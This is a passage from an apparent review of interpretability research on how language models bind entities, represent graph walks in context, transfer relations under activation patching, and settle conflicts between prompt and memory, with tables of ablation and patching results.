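The researchers then made the same kind of swap but had the model complete "The tall character is named". In the second prompt, Alice and Carol had exchanged traits. Replacing the vectors on Alice's and Carol's own sentences changed the answer, but replacing those on Bob's and David's sentences had no effect this time. The results were similar when the question was whether anyone in the list was tall.

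Qwen3-32B answers questions about order using information stored at the *next* person's tokens, and questions about traits using the person's own tokens. Entity-level induction still finds what came next, so success at it is weak evidence of binding. A probe can read Alice's trait from Bob's tokens, but the model doesn't use that copy to answer questions about Alice, so a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. The interventions covered only one model and very regular sentences, each with a single trait, so they don't test whether the model can choose between several relations.

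A further test gave the model two bindings for each object: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model had to complete a sentence such as "Bob is the one who prepares" with "drinks". Guessing scores 50%, and a model that stores only one of the two bindings for each object can reach 75%. Qwen3-32B barely beat chance, and several much larger open models often failed.

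In two controls, most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence, and did much better than on the original sentences when the object came first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob". Two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly succeeded even on the original sentences. They may store two bindings on one token or spread them over neighbouring tokens, but the test doesn't show which. A model that binds separate facts well could still fail a recall test if the facts share a single value token.

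### A map of the graph or a record of neighbours

A more disputed version of the question concerns how a model internally represents its prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 unrelated words on a 4×4 grid and generated a random walk, in which each word is a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the one before. They gave the walk to Llama-3.1-8B and measured the total probability it assigned to valid next words.

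This accuracy rose as the walk got longer, and the model's vectors also changed. When Park and colleagues averaged the vectors for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most, the words formed a grid. The grid appeared shortly before the accuracy rose, so the researchers argued that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

They considered copying as an alternative and rejected it. Their baseline is right whenever the current word has already appeared in the context. For $n$ words and a context of length $l$, they estimate its accuracy as

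$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^l.$$

Llama's accuracy didn't follow this curve or a similar one that required two earlier appearances. But both curves assume perfect copying after one or two examples, so a model whose induction heads become more reliable with repetition would also depart from them. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which reuses the grid task, uses its own baselines only to indicate when copying becomes possible.

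Andy Arditi replied in 2026 with *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a post on the ICLR Blogposts site. Arditi reproduced the grid, as did Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, so the dispute is about what it means. Strict induction solves the task, because any word that followed the current one earlier in the walk must be its neighbour. If the model relies on this rule, removing the heads responsible should hurt:

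| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Preserved |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | Not shown |

For comparison, spreading probability evenly over the 16 words would score about 0.20. Removing the top four induction heads reduced accuracy to about 0.60.

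Arditi also offers an explanation for the grid. In a random walk, the word that a previous-token head records is always a neighbour of the current one. Averaged over many appearances, the vector for word $i$ is then roughly its own vector plus the mean of its neighbours' vectors:

$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j,$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours. Arditi applied this step once to 16 random vectors, and the same kind of plot showed a clear grid. The structure could therefore be a by-product of the circuit that does the copying.

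Ablating the induction heads left the grid intact but cut accuracy by more than half, so the grid isn't enough to produce good predictions. It could still affect them, though. Park and colleagues had shifted the current word's vector along the two plotted directions to another word's place on the grid. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the shift. They describe this as a partial causal role, but even that may overstate the grid's effect. The shift could make the vector resemble the other word itself, and an induction head would then copy that word's successors.

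Arditi's account is also incomplete. Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, so averaging alone doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear. Even with 32 induction heads removed, accuracy kept rising as the walk got longer, which may be due to weaker induction heads or to something else.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) that both mechanisms operate. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring of the same 16 words, and found both shapes in the model's vectors, in separate directions. They argue that copying would have produced a single blend. They don't report trying Arditi's averaging step on the mixed walks, which would be the natural check.

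They also took the vector at the last word of a grid prompt and put it into a ring prompt that ended with the same word. Doing this after layer 26 of 32 moved the model's preferences 86% of the way towards the grid's neighbours. The model even favoured neighbours that the ring prompt had never shown next to that word. This may not show knowledge of unseen links, because the vector came from a 1,400-token grid prompt that almost certainly contained those links, and the model may already have copied the answers into the vector by layer 26.

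A cleaner test would score only links that a short walk has not used in either direction. A model can't predict these links by induction, but it might predict them if it has a map of the grid.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B can use the structure for anything else. Putting the walk in the user's message separated it from the model's answer by a few formatting tokens. The structure formed just as well as before, but the models were much worse at naming a valid next word.

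In a harder task, worked examples each paired a word with the one two rows below it on the grid. Those two words never appear side by side in the walk, so strict induction on the walk can't give the answer. The models scored about 40% on the 4×4 grid, only about 7 points above what guessing could achieve. The six examples and the question use 13 of the 16 words, so guessing among the other three would be right 33% of the time. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some models scored above 75%, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle.

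Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely "inert". Park and colleagues' observation still holds, and their intervention shows that the directions they found can influence predictions. The evidence that the model uses a map is much weaker, and induction explains most of its success at the original task.

### Moving a relation without moving the answer

A vector moved from one prompt to another may already contain the answer. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) uses a control for this problem. Its prompts, such as "The capital of France is", don't contain their answers, and the intervention replaces the vector at the last token.

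Suppose the new vector comes from "The official language of France is", and the output changes from "Paris" to "French". The vector may have carried either the relation or the word "French". To distinguish these, Agarwal also took the vector from a prompt about the wrong entity, "The official language of Japan is". An output of "French" then means that the vector carried the relation and the model applied it to France, while "Japanese" means that the vector carried the answer.

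The table gives the results at the layer where transfer of the relation was strongest in each model.

| Model | Layer | Relation applied to the original entity | Donor's answer copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 of 28 | 82% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14 of 32 | 79% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26 of 36 | 81% | 0% |
| Phi-2 | 20 of 32 | 86% | 11% |

In the middle layers, then, the last token's vector mostly specifies which relation to apply. The donor's answer becomes dominant only in later layers, and until then the information about the entity stays at the entity's own position. In early layers, replacing the vector at "France" with the one at "Japan" changed the answer in 90–100% of cases, while replacing the last token's vector did so in about 2%. The high rate at "France" is expected, since replacing a word's vector in an early layer is almost the same as replacing the word.

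In the late layers, vectors from unrelated prompts also overwrote the answer, in more than 90% of cases at the peak, so a successful swap there is weak evidence about how the model recalls facts. The study covers only fill-in-the-blank prompts and models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Six of its eight kinds of prompt require answers such as plurals, past tenses and opposites, some of which a model could work out by rule.

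The control would also work for facts given in the prompt. In the Ana and Ben example, a tester could take the last vector from a question about Ben's job and put it into a question about Ana's city. If the model then answered "nurse", which is Ana's job, that would mean the relation had moved. If it answered "cook", which is Ben's job, that would mean the answer itself had moved.

### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

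A prompt can also set the two sources of an answer against each other. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, used prompts like this one:

> The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:

"London" has to come from the prompt and "Warsaw" from the weights. The tests covered 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters and used capitals and five other relations.

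They also asked for each fact without the false statement. This control is essential because a model that never stored a fact can't recall it, with or without a conflicting prompt. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the book authors correctly even without the false statement, so their failure to name the real author when it was present isn't evidence that the prompt overrode a stored fact.

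Several factors shifted the choice, though few did so in every model:

| Factor | Usual effect | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | More stored answers | Varies by model family |
| More common country name | More stored answers, in 17 of 31 models | No effect in Qwen3-32B |
| Further training after pretraining | Stored answers up 21 points in Ministral 3 Instruct, down 13 in Qwen3 | Some sizes and relations go the other way |
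| A coherent passage supporting the false claim | More answers from the prompt | None among the 31 models |
| Repeating the false statement once | 85–97% of answers from the prompt | Tested only in Pythia |

The wording of the question had the largest effect. With the question above, Qwen3-14B never gave the stored answer. It gave that answer 71% of the time when the prompt ended with "The capital of Poland is" instead, and 95% of the time with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The first of these endings repeats the false statement word for word, which gives an induction head its best possible match, so the rise from 0% to 71% shows that copying after a match can't be all that decides the outcome.

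The effect of the false statement's position supports the same conclusion. In Pythia-2.8B, the share of answers taken from the prompt rose from 29% to 93% when 128 tokens of unrelated biology text separated the false statement from the question. The share was only 41% when the biology text came first and the false statement came right before the question. A head that favoured the most recent match should have produced more answers from the prompt in the second arrangement than in the first. The biology text had inconsistent effects in other model families, and in some it greatly increased the share of stored answers.

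Negation helps test whether a model is only copying. When the prompt stated that the capital of Poland is *not* London, Pythia-160M chose London about as often as before, while Pythia-12B chose it 42 percentage points less often. The smallest model's behaviour fits a rule of copying the city regardless of the sentence's meaning, but the largest evidently uses the "not" to some extent.

Even so, an answer of "London" doesn't show that the model has bound London to Poland. London is the only city in the basic prompt, so the model could be naming it for that reason alone. Making false statements about several countries and then asking about each would distinguish these explanations, just as asking about both Ana and Ben does.
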